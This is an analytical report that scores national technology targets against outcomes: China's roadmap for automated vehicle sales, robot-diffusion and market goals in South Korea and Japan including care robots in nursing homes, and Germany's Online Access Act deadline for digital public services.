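The National Innovation Center of Intelligent and Connected Vehicles, an industry research body, released a new roadmap on 11 November 2020. It set three targets for automation:

- Level 2 and Level 3 vehicles together would exceed 50% of sales by 2025 and reach 70% by 2030.
- Level 4 vehicles would be in commercial use by 2025.
- Level 4 vehicles would make up 20% of sales in 2030.

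Nikkei Asian Review described the first target as double the previous goal, meaning the 25% goal from 2017. The target kept the same share as the 2018 draft but set the deadline five years later.

The centre wrote the roadmap at the direction of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates carmakers. The centre's chief scientist said it would support the government's planning and serve as a "decision-making reference", according to *Roadmap lays out path for connected vehicles* (Zhang, 2020). The targets were therefore semi-official. The ministry intended to base policy on them, but they did not bind carmakers. They count here as government targets because the ministry directed the work, though missing them would have embarrassed the ministry less than missing targets set in its own name.

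### Past 50% with time to spare

From January to July 2025, carmakers sold 7.76 million new passenger cars with Level 2 functions in China, 62.58% of the total, according to Xinhua's *China Establishes Full Industrial Chain for Key Intelligent Connected Vehicle Technologies* (2025). The ministry put the share for all of 2025 at 64.9%, according to Gasgoo's *Smart Driving Installation Rate Exceeds 70%, Trust Test Has Just Begun* (2026). Against the 50% target, that is an attainment ratio of 1.3. The share rose 48.7 percentage points from 16.2% in 2020, while reaching the target required a rise of 33.8 points.

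The share had been 42.4% in the first half of 2023, according to Xinhua's *Over 40% new cars in China have combined driver assistance* (2023). If it grew steadily after that, it passed 50% around the beginning of 2024. That would make the slip ratio about 0.6 for the 2020 roadmap and about 2 for the 2018 draft, which had set the same target.

A stricter reading is less flattering. The roadmap's shares referred to all vehicle sales, including trucks and buses, whereas the ministry's results cover passenger cars. China's vehicle sales in 2025 came to 34.4 million, according to Xinhua's *Intelligent connected NEVs set to boost China's auto industry upgrade* (2026). The figures for January to July imply roughly 14 million passenger cars with Level 2 over the full year:

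7.76 million ÷ 62.58% = 12.4 million passenger cars in seven months

12.4 million × 12 ÷ 7 × 64.9% = 13.8 million with Level 2 in the year

13.8 million ÷ 34.4 million = 40%

On this reading the attainment ratio is about 0.8. But 40% is close to a minimum. It assumes that no truck or bus had the functions, and the 34.4 million includes exports, which the ministry's passenger-car figure seems to leave out. Without exports the share might be about half. Most readers of the roadmap probably had passenger cars in mind, so it is fair to call the target met.

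### No Level 3 in the total

None of the 64.9% was Level 3. In December 2025, the last month before the deadline, the ministry conditionally approved the first two Level 3 models. The approval allowed pilot operations in designated areas of Beijing and Chongqing (Li, *Shift in intelligent EVs enthuses consumers*, 2026). The pilot fleet began running in January 2026 on set routes such as an airport expressway. By mid-October, one of the two models had covered more than 150,000 km (Xinhua, *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition*, 2026), a distance that a thousand private motorists would cover in a few days.

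The roadmap's target combined Level 3 with an easier level of automation, and the easier level accounted for all the sales that met it. China would have completely missed a separate Level 3 target, even one of 1% of sales. An outsider who read in 2020 that half of new cars would have "self-driving tech" by 2025, and then heard that China had beaten the target, could easily have concluded that Chinese drivers no longer had to watch the road.

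The ministry's officials consistently describe the result as Level 2 "combined driver assistance". Until the government introduced a mandatory standard for such systems in 2026, however, carmakers advertised "L2.5" and "L2.9", which are not levels on any official scale, according to Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026).

News of permits can also make Level 3 look closer than it is. Soon after the December approvals, BYD, Xiaomi and several other companies announced Level 3 permits that allowed only testing. BYD, China's largest carmaker, had held such a permit since July 2023, and on 2 December 2026 it announced another, for speeds of up to 120 km/h. A senior BYD executive thinks commercial Level 3 cars could arrive in 2028, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

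Other companies are more optimistic. Changan, a state-owned carmaker, expects to mass-produce Level 3 cars in 2027. Volkswagen's Chinese business could deliver Level 3 in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, according to a broker's note in 界面新闻's *华泰证券：L3落地将是智驾产业重要里程碑* (2026). In August 2026, the research firm Counterpoint expected private buyers to wait another two to three years for Level 3 cars, according to 财闻's *机构：预计L3自动驾驶面向个人市场的开放，还将耗时2至3年* (2026). Counterpoint thinks the government will approve small batches before allowing large-scale sales.

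Changing the law again took longer than officials had expected. In 2020, China was considering easing its rules for self-driving vehicles on public roads as early as 2021. Its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). Deciding who is responsible for accidents was another obstacle, as in Britain, and the December 2025 approvals settled this only provisionally.

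### Level 4 taxis, but no Level 4 cars to buy

Whether China met its Level 4 target for 2025 depends on which account of the roadmap is used. Nikkei Asian Review wrote that Level 4 vehicles would be "on the market", but Zhang's fuller account limits the promise to commercial applications in certain areas and situations. China met the target as Zhang describes it, because robotaxis were operating commercially in Shanghai by the summer of 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026). Beijing also had a commercial service.

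There is no sign that private buyers in China can buy a Level 4 car in December 2026, which is unsurprising because Level 3 is still in pilots. Counterpoint describes Level 4 as a product for commercial operators. He Xiaopeng, head of the carmaker XPeng, expects the technology to be ready in the second half of 2028 but thinks the rules may not follow until some time between then and 2032, according to National Business Daily's *自动驾驶时间表渐明* (2026).

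| Target | Deadline | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of new vehicles partly or fully automated (2018 draft) | 2020 | 16.2% of passenger cars | Missed; slip ratio about 2 |
| Levels 2 and 3 above 50% of sales (2020 roadmap) | 2025 | 64.9% of passenger cars, all Level 2 | Met; slip ratio about 0.6 |
| Level 4 in commercial use in limited areas (2020 roadmap) | 2025 | Robotaxis in several cities | Met |
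| Level 4 at 20% of sales (2020 roadmap) | 2030 | None on sale to private buyers by late 2026 | Deadline still to come |

### Why Level 2 spread

The simplest explanation is that carmakers were already selling cars with Level 2 systems. They reportedly launched nearly 100 new models with Level 2 in the first nine months of 2020, so the 2025 target required wider adoption of an existing technology. The Level 3 target required new law and a system that could drive without constant human supervision.

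This explains the difference between the levels but not why the 2018 draft failed, since it was also mainly a diffusion target. The draft required adoption to grow too quickly. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of new cars with Level 2 rose by almost 10 points a year, while the 2020 roadmap needed fewer than 7. The 2018 draft would have needed more than 13, even if a tenth of new cars had already had such functions at the end of 2017. Even when a product already exists, a target is achievable only if the deadline leaves enough time for carmakers to redesign their models and for buyers to choose them.

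Level 2 has also moved into cheaper cars, which is consistent with its cost falling. Among electric and plug-in hybrid cars priced below 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), the share with Level 2 rose from 17.4% to 37.8% during 2025, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Huawei, which supplies driver-assistance systems to many Chinese carmakers, planned to increase the number of models using its systems from 30 in November 2025 to more than 80 by the end of 2026, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Huawei expands Qiankun ADS to 80 vehicle models*. The plan included cheaper versions for the mass market.

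It is harder to say how much of this the government caused. The head of the carmakers' association credited policy as well as better sensors, chips and software, according to the Chinese news site 环球网. But the association is an industry lobby and has little reason to play down the ministry's role.

The same roadmap also set a target for half of new cars in 2025 to have C-V2X, which lets cars exchange data wirelessly with one another and with roadside equipment. According to the ministry's figures for January to July 2025, just over 3 million vehicles had 5G and C-V2X, about a quarter of new passenger cars if the number covers the same seven months. Level 2 and C-V2X had the same target, deadline and ministry backing, but only Level 2 reached half. A driver can use lane-keeping on the day of purchase, whereas C-V2X does little until other cars and roads have it too, so carmakers could win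 customers far more easily with Level 2. This rough comparison suggests that competition mattered more than the roadmap.

Policy may also have helped indirectly by supporting electric cars. Sales of electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles grew from 1.37 million in 2020 to 16.49 million in 2025, according to People's Daily's *工信部等多部门发文：推动智能网联新能源汽车产业高质量发展* (2026), and these vehicles are somewhat more likely to have Level 2. By December 2025, 77.3% of them had it, up 13 points during the year, compared with 64.9% of all passenger cars over the whole year. The gap is small enough that petrol cars must also have been gaining Level 2 quickly, so growth in electric car sales explains only part of Level 2's spread.

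### Higher targets for Level 2, lower ones for Level 4

In October 2025, another industry body, the China Society of Automotive Engineers, published a new roadmap under the ministry's guidance. More than 2,000 experts worked on it, according to *China unveils roadmap for 85% passenger NEV sales* (Li, 2025). The 2025 targets below come from *汽车向智能移动空间演进* (China Consumer News, 2025).

| | 2020 roadmap | 2025 roadmap |
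|---|---|---|
| Level 2 and Level 3 | 70% of sales in 2030 | Level 2 or above in all new passenger cars by 2030 |
| Level 4 in 2030 | 20% of sales | Sales of taxis and other service vehicles on the scale of 100,000 |
| Level 4 later | No share reported | Service vehicles on the scale of 1 million in 2035; standard in new connected cars by 2040 |

At 2025 sales levels, 20% would be about 6.9 million vehicles a year, almost 70 times the new figure of 100,000. The comparison is inexact because the new figure excludes private cars, but given the companies' own dates, private sales are unlikely to fill much of the gap by 2030.

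The new roadmap again puts Level 2 in the same category as higher levels, so carmakers could meet the 2030 target without selling any Level 3 cars. In October 2026, Wan Gang, a former science minister, separately forecast that Level 3 would pass 35% of new cars by 2030. If sales start in 2027, Level 3's share would have to grow from zero by about 12 percentage points a year, faster than Level 2's share grew when it was already an established product.

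The government's own plan is vaguer about automated driving. In September 2026, nine ministries set goals for the car industry in 2030, according to China Daily's *China sets 2030 targets for smart, connected NEVs* (2026). They want electric and plug-in hybrid models to make up 70% of new passenger cars and 40% of new commercial vehicles. For vehicles with automated driving, they ask only for "large-scale application" and set no target for their share of sales.

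## Robots in homes and care in South Korea and Japan

In 2006, South Korea's information ministry wanted a robot in every home by 2020. A suitable product was already on sale, because LG had been selling robot vacuum cleaners since 2003. Chinese carmakers also met their target for Level 2 and Level 3 cars with an existing product, but they only had to reach half of new cars, which was far easier than reaching every home. South Korea didn't come close. Later targets in both South Korea and Japan were for the value of the robot market, which is easier to count but a poor guide to how many people use robots.

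### A robot in every South Korean home

South Korea's government planned to put a robot in every household between 2015 and 2020, according to the New York Times' *In a Wired South Korea, Robots Will Feel Right at Home* (2006). It also planned a trial in about 1,000 homes and 40 kindergartens in autumn 2006. *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (2006), a news agency report, describes five types of wheeled robot that would clean, read to children, look after pets and identify visitors. The robots would do most of their computing over the internet and cost $1,000 to $2,000 each. The plan was more plausible because 72% of households already had broadband.

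The 2010 date given in some accounts was the personal goal of Oh Sang-rok, the ministry's project manager, and should not count as a government target. Using it would raise the minimum slip ratio from 1.4 to more than 4.

If robot vacuum cleaners count, this was a diffusion target, but if only a networked household helper counts, it was a threshold target, because nobody was yet selling one widely. Officials seem to have had the helper in mind, since cleaning was only one of the jobs the robots did in the trial. But South Korea's industry statistics class household robots, including vacuum cleaners, as "personal service robots", which gives some official support for counting them.

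There doesn't seem to be a reliable public figure for the share of homes with any robot in 2020, but sales give a rough idea. South Korean sales of personal service robots were 345 billion won in 2015, according to Invest Korea, the national investment agency. They were about 394 billion won in 2020, based on shares in Park, in *Robot Industry Sales 5.4 Trillion Won... Growth Rate Low at 2.6%*. If sales stayed between those levels in the intervening years, the total for the six years was:

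6 × 370 billion won = 2.2 trillion won

2.2 trillion won ÷ 20 million households = 110,000 won, or about $100, per household

At the lowest price the ministry had expected, that sum would buy a robot for one home in ten. At 300,000 won each, a plausible price for a simple vacuum cleaner, it would buy one for just over a third of homes. The true share is uncertain because the sales include educational robots, replacements and probably exports, and may leave out foreign brands. Even so, the target was clearly missed at either price, and it remains unmet more than 20 years after the announcement.

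### Four trillion won, then twenty

In April 2009, a council chaired by President Lee Myung-bak adopted a plan for the whole robot industry. The plan aimed for a domestic market of 4 trillion won by 2013, and for domestic production of 20 trillion won and a fifth of the world market by 2018 (Kim, 2009, *Korea Looks to Become Robot Powerhouse*).

| Year | Target | Reported market or sales |
|---|---|---|
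| 2013 | 4 trillion won | Below target, judging by 2014 |
| 2014 | | About 3.7 trillion won |
| 2015 | | 4.17 trillion won |
| 2018 | 20 trillion won | 5.80 trillion won |
| 2020 | | 5.47 trillion won |

The market passed the first target about two years late, a slip ratio of roughly 1.4. The industry missed the second by much more, with an attainment ratio of 0.29, and sales then fell. Going from 4 trillion to 20 trillion won in five years would have required growth of 38% a year, but the industry grew by about 12% a year between 2015 and 2018. The comparison is a little loose, because the first target was for the domestic market and the second was for production, but using a different measure would not close a gap of 14 trillion won.

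These totals are also a poor measure of robot use in homes, because the government could have met its market targets through growth in factory robot sales alone. In 2020, manufacturing robots made up 52.4% of sales, parts and software another 32%, and personal service robots 7.2%. The industry's sales grew by 1.3 trillion won between 2015 and 2020, and personal service robots contributed about 50 billion won of that.

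Invest Korea acknowledged that service robots had not found a sizable market, even though the country had concentrated on them for a decade. By then the government and companies were turning to surgical robots and to robot arms that work beside people in factories.

### Japan's trillion-yen markets

In March 2009, a panel at Japan's economy ministry projected that care robots would be in Japanese households within five years, The Japan Times reported. Officials expected the domestic robot market to reach about ¥6.2 trillion in 2025, with ¥4.2 trillion linked to care. These were forecasts, so this report does not score them, but the government used the panel's projection as a reason to speed up work on safety standards.

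Japan's government set numerical targets in February 2015 in its *New Robot Strategy* (Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization, 2015). The targets for 2020 were to double the market for factory robots from ¥600 billion to ¥1.2 trillion and to expand the market for all other robots, including those for care, twentyfold, from ¥60 billion to ¥1.2 trillion. The second target required growth of about 80% a year for five years.

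Whether Japan came close to the factory target depends heavily on what "market" means. The table uses 2019 results from the *2019年度事業報告書* (2020) of the robot manufacturers' association, 日本ロボット工業会.

| Measure for 2019 | Companies covered | Amount | Share of ¥1.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Whole industry (estimate) | ¥824 billion | 0.69 |
| Production | Whole industry (estimate) | ¥780 billion | 0.65 |
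| Production | Association members | ¥650 billion | 0.54 |
| Shipments within Japan | Association members | ¥204 billion | 0.17 |

Production includes robots for export, which account for about 70% of demand. Orders include robots that factories have not yet built. Only domestic shipments reflect robots going into use in Japan, and their ratio is by far the lowest. The measures can move in opposite directions, as in 2019, when members' domestic shipments rose by 3.3% in value while their exports fell by 16.3%.

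Japan was already on course to miss the target before COVID-19 had spread widely. At the start of 2020, the association expected production of ¥830 billion that year, which would have been an attainment ratio of 0.69. The starting level of ¥600 billion probably included exports too, so production is likely the closest match to what officials meant. On that measure, Japan had achieved about 30% of the promised increase by 2019.

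The target for other robots is harder to assess, partly because "service robot" had no agreed definition. *ロボット産業を取り巻く近況* (Mori, 2020), a February 2020 paper from a machinery industry research institute, concluded that the promised "robot revolution" could hardly be said to have happened. Companies had launched many new service robots but often withdrew them within a few years without creating a large market.

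The 2015 strategy also proposed that cars, household appliances, mobile phones and houses could all become types of robot as sensors and AI improved. Officials could therefore have claimed success by counting even a small part of Japan's car sales, which would have taken the market past ¥1.2 trillion. To its credit, the government did not do this. In its new robot strategy, *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026), it admitted that robots had not spread as widely as it had first hoped and that the market had remained limited. It gave no final figure for either half of the 2015 target.

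The 2009 forecast of ¥6.2 trillion for 2025 was even further off. Sales of factory robots within Japan would have had to grow thirtyfold in six years to reach that figure, so service robots would have had to supply nearly all of it. The government has admitted that the market was limited, which rules that out.

Market value would be a poor measure of use even if everyone counted it the same way. If the price of a care robot halves and nursing homes buy 50% more of them, more residents benefit but the market's value falls by a quarter. Forecasting how many people will use robots requires a count of users or machines.

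### Robots in nursing homes

The data are better for nursing homes, because an annual survey of Japanese care providers has included questions about robots since 2016. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) used its 2017 responses from 857 homes and found that 26% had at least one robot, up from 17.6% a year earlier.

| Type of robot | Share of homes, 2017 |
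|---|---|
| Monitoring, such as detecting that a resident has left the bed or fallen | 14.9% |
| Helping staff to lift or move residents | 7.7% |
| Helping residents to walk, wash or use the toilet | 5.3% |
| Communication and company | 2.8% |

The most common "robot" was therefore a device that alerts staff, who then do the work. Between 8% and 13% of homes had a machine that physically helped with moving or personal care, depending on how many had both kinds. A home with one device counts the same as a home with one in every room, so the 26% doesn't measure how many residents benefited.

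Eggleston and colleagues studied how the robots affected staffing. Homes that bought robots were larger than those that didn't, and 59% of them were trying to raise wages to keep staff, compared with 45% of the others. Because a simple comparison of the two groups would mislead, the economists used differences in subsidies between prefectures. From 2015, the national government gave prefectures money that they could spend on care robots, and some planned to subsidise many more than others. On average, prefectures planned to subsidise about one robot for every five homes.

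The economists first estimated how much a prefecture's planned subsidies raised the chance that a home had a robot, then estimated how staffing differed because of that extra adoption. This works only if the subsidies had no other link to staffing. A prefecture with a severe shortage of care workers, for example, might both subsidise more robots and have unusual staffing. The economists adjusted for local unemployment, wages, the number of elderly people and other subsidies, which reduces this problem but can't rule it out.

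The researchers found that robots increased the number of care workers by 28% and nurses by 39%. The whole increase was among non-regular staff, who have more flexible contracts and often work part-time. Nursing homes with robots had less difficulty keeping staff, but their regular nurses earned less per month, perhaps because monitoring devices reduced their night shifts.

The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase means about 12 more people, which is a large effect for a few bed sensors or lifting aids. The simple comparison showed robot owners with only 3% to 8% more staff. The larger estimate may apply mainly to homes that bought robots because of a subsidy, or it may reflect something else about the prefectures that offered generous subsidies. A revised version of the study appeared in a journal in August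 2026, according to Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage*, but its data still come from 2017.

If the findings are roughly right, robots help care homes attract and keep workers rather than manage with fewer. Officials don't seem to expect robots to end the shortage either. In a June 2026 presentation, Japan's health ministry put the number of care workers needed in fiscal 2040 at 2.72 million, compared with 2.15 million employed in fiscal 2022.

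### Why care robots spread slowly

The robots could do too little. Mori points out that engineers developed robot arms for factories, where everything is in a known place and people stay out of the way. In a nursing home, objects move around and people are always nearby. Developers had built machines that could lift a resident out of bed, but none that could handle the range of things that happen on an ordinary shift. A patrol robot could go to a resident who had fallen and send back pictures, but it could not help the person.

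Vogt and König (2021), in *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan*, visited four care homes in early 2019 and interviewed their managers. Staff were reluctant to use robots, which often needed extra adjustments during the task they were supposed to make easier. Managers saw ordinary information technology, such as record-keeping software, save more time. Four homes are a small sample, but a government pilot in 40 homes had similar results. Monitoring devices reduced the burden on staff. Lifting machines made the work safer, but workers found that they took time to use.

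The financial case for robots was weak as well. The government sets the price of publicly insured care, so a home can't raise its fees to recover the cost of a robot. Care workers were also cheap to employ, earning an average of ¥965 an hour in 2017, only ¥63 above the average minimum wage. Subsidies typically covered half the cost of a robot, up to ¥100,000, so homes got less than half back on devices costing more than ¥200,000. This probably favoured simple sensors over lifting machines. From April 2018, prefectures could pay up to ¥300,000.

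Staffing rules are a less likely explanation. Homes must have at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents, which could stop them from replacing people with machines. But the homes in the survey had far more staff than the minimum, so most could have cut jobs if robots had made that possible.

Buyers also lacked good evidence that the devices were worth having. The Japan Research Institute (2025), a consultancy, was still asking what proof of benefit would interest care providers, many of which kept records on paper and communicated by fax. Low demand kept prices high, because manufacturers would not invest in mass production until they had more buyers, who were put off by the price. In its 2026 strategy, the government blames this vicious circle for much of the earlier disappointment. It also blames a shortage of specialist firms that fit robots into a workplace and keep them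 running.

### Ten million robots by 2040

The new strategy aims to put about 10 million AI robots into use in Japan by 2040. *AIロボティクス戦略*, the Cabinet Secretariat's summary of the original March 2026 version, includes the same general goals but no number of robots. Officials added the target in a revision two months later, along with plans for particular industries.

Those plans, in *各分野別のＡＩロボティクス実装ロードマップ* (2026), include interim targets for some fields:

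| Field | 2030 | 2040 | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing in small batches | 160,000 | 2.21 million | 30% |
| Warehouses and delivery | 80,000 | 1.6 million | 35% |

The new target is better than the 2015 one in several ways. It counts machines, so exports and price changes can't distort it. It focuses on robots that can do several jobs and excludes drones and self-driving vehicles, such as Japan's driverless buses. The interim numbers will also show by the end of 2030 whether the programme is on course.

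The Japanese verb in the target means "introduce", and officials have not made clear whether a robot that a company buys in 2028 and scraps in 2035 will count in 2040. If it does, far fewer than 10 million robots might be working at the deadline. The field estimates assume that the government can use all the policy resources it needs, and officials could later cite that condition to excuse a shortfall.

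Japan's earlier strategies funded development and trials first, in the hope that buyers would follow. The government now plans to create demand at the same time, by buying robots for disaster response, construction and defence and by reducing the risk for large private customers. In 2015, it wanted a ¥100 billion robot project that included private investment. It may now provide up to ¥1 trillion over five years for a Japanese AI model, depending on results, according to *Japan aims for 10 million AI robots to work* (Thanh Hà). *Japan Targets 10 Million AI Robots by 2040* (Ticong, 2026) links this funding to AI for robots and to the country's labour shortages.

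The technology is the strongest reason to expect a better result this time. Older robots needed an engineer to program each movement, which made them too expensive for small or varied jobs. AI models that turn camera images and spoken instructions into movements could remove much of that work. But according to the roadmap, robots that relied on AI in 2026 could do only simple tasks and had problems with speed and accuracy. Walking robots had trouble staying stable even in simple surroundings. Officials don't expect robots to do work that needs fingers until after about 2030.

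The plans for care are correspondingly modest. By 2030, officials want robots to record data, serve and clear away meals, and tidy rooms. These early tasks do not include lifting, washing or dressing residents, which are much of what makes the job hard. The strategy's 18 fields do not include private homes. The government hopes robots will spread to housework later. Seventeen years earlier, its own panel expected care robots in households within five years.

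The total is also far above past levels. Japan had about 300,000 industrial robots in operation in 2012, after three decades as a world leader. Reaching 10 million by the end of 2040 would take almost 700,000 new robots a year, even if none wore out. That is about 15 times the 44,501 that the association's members shipped within Japan in 2019. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because small mobile robots should be easier to make and install than factory arms.

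## Online public services in Germany, Britain and Denmark

Germany's Online Access Act set a deadline of the end of 2022 for putting 575 groups of public services online. Sources disagree on how many were online by then. Some say 33 and others say 105, while the federal auditors put the share of services online at 19%. Britain had set a similar target in 1999 and came close to meeting it on paper. Denmark went further and required its residents to use a digital service.

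### Why sources give 33, 105 and 19%

The Act became law in August 2017 and gave authorities a little over five years. Officials sorted thousands of individual services, such as granting a particular permit, into the 575 bundles. *Behörden-Digimeter 2026* (Büchel, Gruben and Röhl, 2026) puts the average at about 13 services per bundle, but some bundles contain only one and others hundreds. Büchel, Gruben and Röhl work for the German Economic Institute (IW), which employers finance, and wrote the study for INSM, a business lobby group. Their counts come from official data.

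The lowest figure comes from the National Regulatory Control Council (NKR), which advises the federal government on red tape. Its *Jahresbericht 2022* (2022) reported that 33 bundles were available nationwide two months before the deadline. The government's public dashboard showed 80 at about the same time, according to INSM's *Behörden-Digimeter* (2022), so the council evidently applied a stricter test.

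The figure of 105 is the dashboard's count at the start of January 2023, according to *Verwaltungsdigitalisierung in Deutschland* (Röhl, 2023). The dashboard had shown 80 in both March and October 2022, so authorities added the other 25 in the last few weeks of the year.

The 19% is a share of individual services. *Digitization of administration*, by Germany's federal audit office (Bundesrechnungshof), splits it into 4% that met the Act's requirements and 15% that were online in a less complete form. A service counted as online even if only one municipality offered it.

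| Figure | Unit | Where it had to be available | What had to work online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 of 575 | Bundles | Everywhere | More than the dashboard required |
| 105 of 575 | Bundles with at least one service online | Everywhere | The application (level 2) |
| 375 of 575 | Bundles with at least one service online | At least one municipality in North Rhine-Westphalia | The application (level 2) |
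| 19% | Single services | At least one municipality | The application (level 2) |
| 4% | Single services | At least one municipality | The whole process, including documents and decision (level 3) |

The dashboard's 105 out of 575, or 18%, is close to the auditors' 19% only by coincidence. The dashboard's count used a strict standard for geographic coverage and a lenient one for the contents of a bundle, while the auditors' figure used the reverse.

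The Act required every authority to reach level 3. The strict attainment ratio is at most 0.04, and may be lower, because many of the services in that 4% were missing from most of the country. On the dashboard's lenient reading, the ratio is 0.18. Judged only by North Rhine-Westphalia's total of 375, Germany would have appeared to be two-thirds of the way to the target.

### Did the ministry embellish its progress?

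In April 2022, the federal auditors accused the interior ministry of embellishing its progress. They objected that the ministry gave each bundle of services the level of its most advanced service. For example, the bundle for aviation staff examinations and licences contains 83 services, and the ministry rated the whole bundle level 3 if one of them reached that level. The ministry also described bundles as available online from level 2, although applicants might still have to post their supporting documents.

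In October 2021, the ministry told a federal IT committee that 85 of the 115 bundles for which the federal government was solely responsible, or 74%, had something online. The auditors counted the 1,532 single services in those bundles and found 313 online, or 20%. Only 58 of the 1,532, or 3.8%, were complete.

The ministry denied the charge. It said that the number of known single services had grown so much in three years that a percentage based on them would confuse people, whereas the number of bundles stayed fixed. It also argued that counting single services misrepresents steady work, because the count jumps whenever a large project finishes.

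The catalogue contained 7,509 services in January 2026, and Deutscher Bundestag's *Anstieg bei digitalen Verwaltungsangeboten* (2026) gives 7,981 for December. If the two lists are comparable, the catalogue grew enough that authorities could have put hundreds of services online during the year without raising the percentage much. This is a reason to publish both counts, but it does not justify calling a bundle of 83 services available because one of them is. Since July 2025, the government's dashboard has listed single services instead of bundles.

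### From 105 to 171 in three years

Büchel and colleagues applied the old method to the new data, so the bundles available nationwide can be tracked over time. The figures for the two years in between come from INSM's *Digitale Verwaltung* (2024) and The Local (2025), an English-language news site.

| Start of | Bundles with at least one service available nationwide | Increase over the year |
|---|---|---|
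| 2023 | 105 of 575 | |
| 2024 | 153 of 575 | 48 |
| 2025 | 166 of 575 | 13 |
| 2026 | 171 of 577 | 5 |

IW's *Behörden-Digimeter 2025* (2025) gives a different figure, 196 for January 2025, but this is probably the count for Saarland, the state with the fewest bundles available statewide. Each state's total includes the nationwide services, so even the lowest state total can be well above the national figure.

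The bundle count overstates the slowdown, because a bundle that already counts as online is not counted again when authorities add more of its services. The number of single services available nationwide rose from 733 in December 2024 to 827 a year later, according to Land Sachsen-Anhalt's *70. OZG-Sprechstunde* (2025). That is an increase of 13%, compared with 3% for bundles. Even so, Büchel and colleagues found that just 11% of the 7,509 single services were available nationwide in January 2026, and nobody had checked whether most of those had reached level 3.

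They also projected each state's progress from its average pace since the deadline. North Rhine-Westphalia, the fastest, would have at least one service online statewide in every bundle by about autumn 2031, and Saxony, the slowest, in early 2045. Those dates would give slip ratios of 2.6 and 5.1, and most individual services could still be offline then. The projections assume that the remaining bundles are no harder than the finished ones, which is doubtful. For now the target is an open case, with a slip ratio of at least 1.7.

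However, counting only services that are available nationwide can understate progress. By the end of 2024, people could register a change of address online in 15 of Germany's 20 largest cities, and more than 35 million people lived in municipalities that offered the service, according to heise online's *Online Access Act*. That is about 40% of the population, but the nationwide count did not include the service.

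### The shorter lists

As the deadline approached, officials focused on shorter lists, and sources disagree about what was on them. Röhl describes a goal of having at least 115 bundles available nationwide by the end of 2022, which the final count of 105 narrowly missed. INSM describes an acceleration programme for only 35, as do the opposition members of parliament whose questions appear in Bundesregierung's *Digitale Verwaltung*, a government reply of August 2022. Röhl may have combined two lists, since 115 is also the number of purely federal bundles. Neither list was finished on time. In October, INSM reported that even the 35 would not be available everywhere by the end of the year.

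The interior ministry later announced that all 115 federal bundles were online by the end of 2024 and that the federal government had "fully achieved" its goals. If so, the slip ratio for this part of the Act is 1.4 on a lenient reading. On a strict reading, the federal government has not finished, because only 36% of its single services had reached level 3 by January 2026.

Bundesrechnungshof's *Verwaltungsdigitalisierung* (2025) criticized the goal itself. The government was already legally required to offer all its services online from 2023, but its digital strategy of April 2023 set a target that covered only some of them and would not be assessed until 2025. Success was easier to claim against this weaker target.

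### Sixteen states and 11,000 municipalities

The Act was a federal law, but states and municipalities provide about three-quarters of the services and are much further behind than the federal government.

| Responsible for the service | Single services, January 2026 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 1,668 | 36% | 33% |
| States and municipalities | 5,146 | 14% | 13% |

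The gap is wider than these percentages show, because a state or municipal service counts as available even if only one municipality offers it. Of the 823 services available nationwide in January 2026, states or municipalities were responsible for only 18.

The federal government could do little about this. Municipalities are constitutionally part of the states, and in its 2022 reply the government described its role towards them as adviser and moderator. Röhl notes that there was no legal way to make municipalities adopt a finished service quickly. There was also no penalty for missing the deadline, whereas American railways risked fines if they missed theirs for automatic brakes.

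The federal government therefore relied on sharing. Under a principle called "one for all", one state would develop a service at federal expense and the others would adopt it. heise online's *Federal Audit Office* (2024) reports what the auditors found in July 2024:

- The federal government had paid for 306 shared services.
- 264 of them were online in at least one state or municipality.
- 14 of them, or 5%, counted as nationwide.

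A service counted as "nationwide" if nine of the 16 states offered it and it reached at least half of the people living in those states. This means a service could in principle qualify while being unavailable to most Germans.

States told the auditors that they could not connect the shared services to their own IT systems, that data standards differed, or that they already had another product. Some saw too little local demand. The auditors blamed the interior ministry for releasing money without first checking whether anyone else wanted the services. The ministry replied that it had considered value for money and had let the states test prototypes.

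In 2022, state auditors in Lower Saxony questioned 12 counties, towns and municipalities for their report *Digitales Rathaus* (Niedersächsischer Landesrechnungshof, 2022). Less than two months before the deadline, most could not say when they would offer their services fully online. Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania offered a shared service for building permits, but none of the building authorities among the 12 used it. All 12 had volunteered for the study, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most local governments.

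States can share online services that one of them has developed. The city-state of Bremen developed an online application for parental allowance that almost the whole country now uses, with Brandenburg the main exception. Bremen also led the work on a bundle of 32 services for registering a craft business. Bremen and six other states have about 90% of these services at level 2, but two states have none at that level. Parental allowance is easier to share because it is a single service with the same purpose everywhere.

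Federalism alone does not explain the delays, since Austria is also a federation and has built common portals that work. The German interior ministry took almost half of the statutory period to work out which services the Act covered and in what order to digitise them, according to the federal auditors, and its technical requirements came late. Half of the €3.5 billion in federal funding was still unspent at the deadline, so money was not the main constraint. Many services also lacked a simple way for applicants to prove their identity, which level 3 often requires.

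### A deadline for the federal government only

Parliament amended the Act in July 2024, a year and a half after the deadline. The new version has no overall deadline for putting services online. Its 2029 deadline for fully digital processing applies only to federal authorities, so states and municipalities, which have the most left to do, have no equivalent deadline. In 2023, Röhl criticised an early version of this plan for removing the discipline of a deadline. That criticism is plausible, although the first deadline had very little effect outside the federal government.

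Officials have since set smaller targets and met at least one. According to Hesse (2026), in *Deutschland digitalisiert 13 Behördendienste*, the federal government planned to have ten services fully digital by the end of October 2026 and announced 13. The attainment ratio is 1.3, but the target was about one-sixtieth the size of the original if each service is counted as one bundle.

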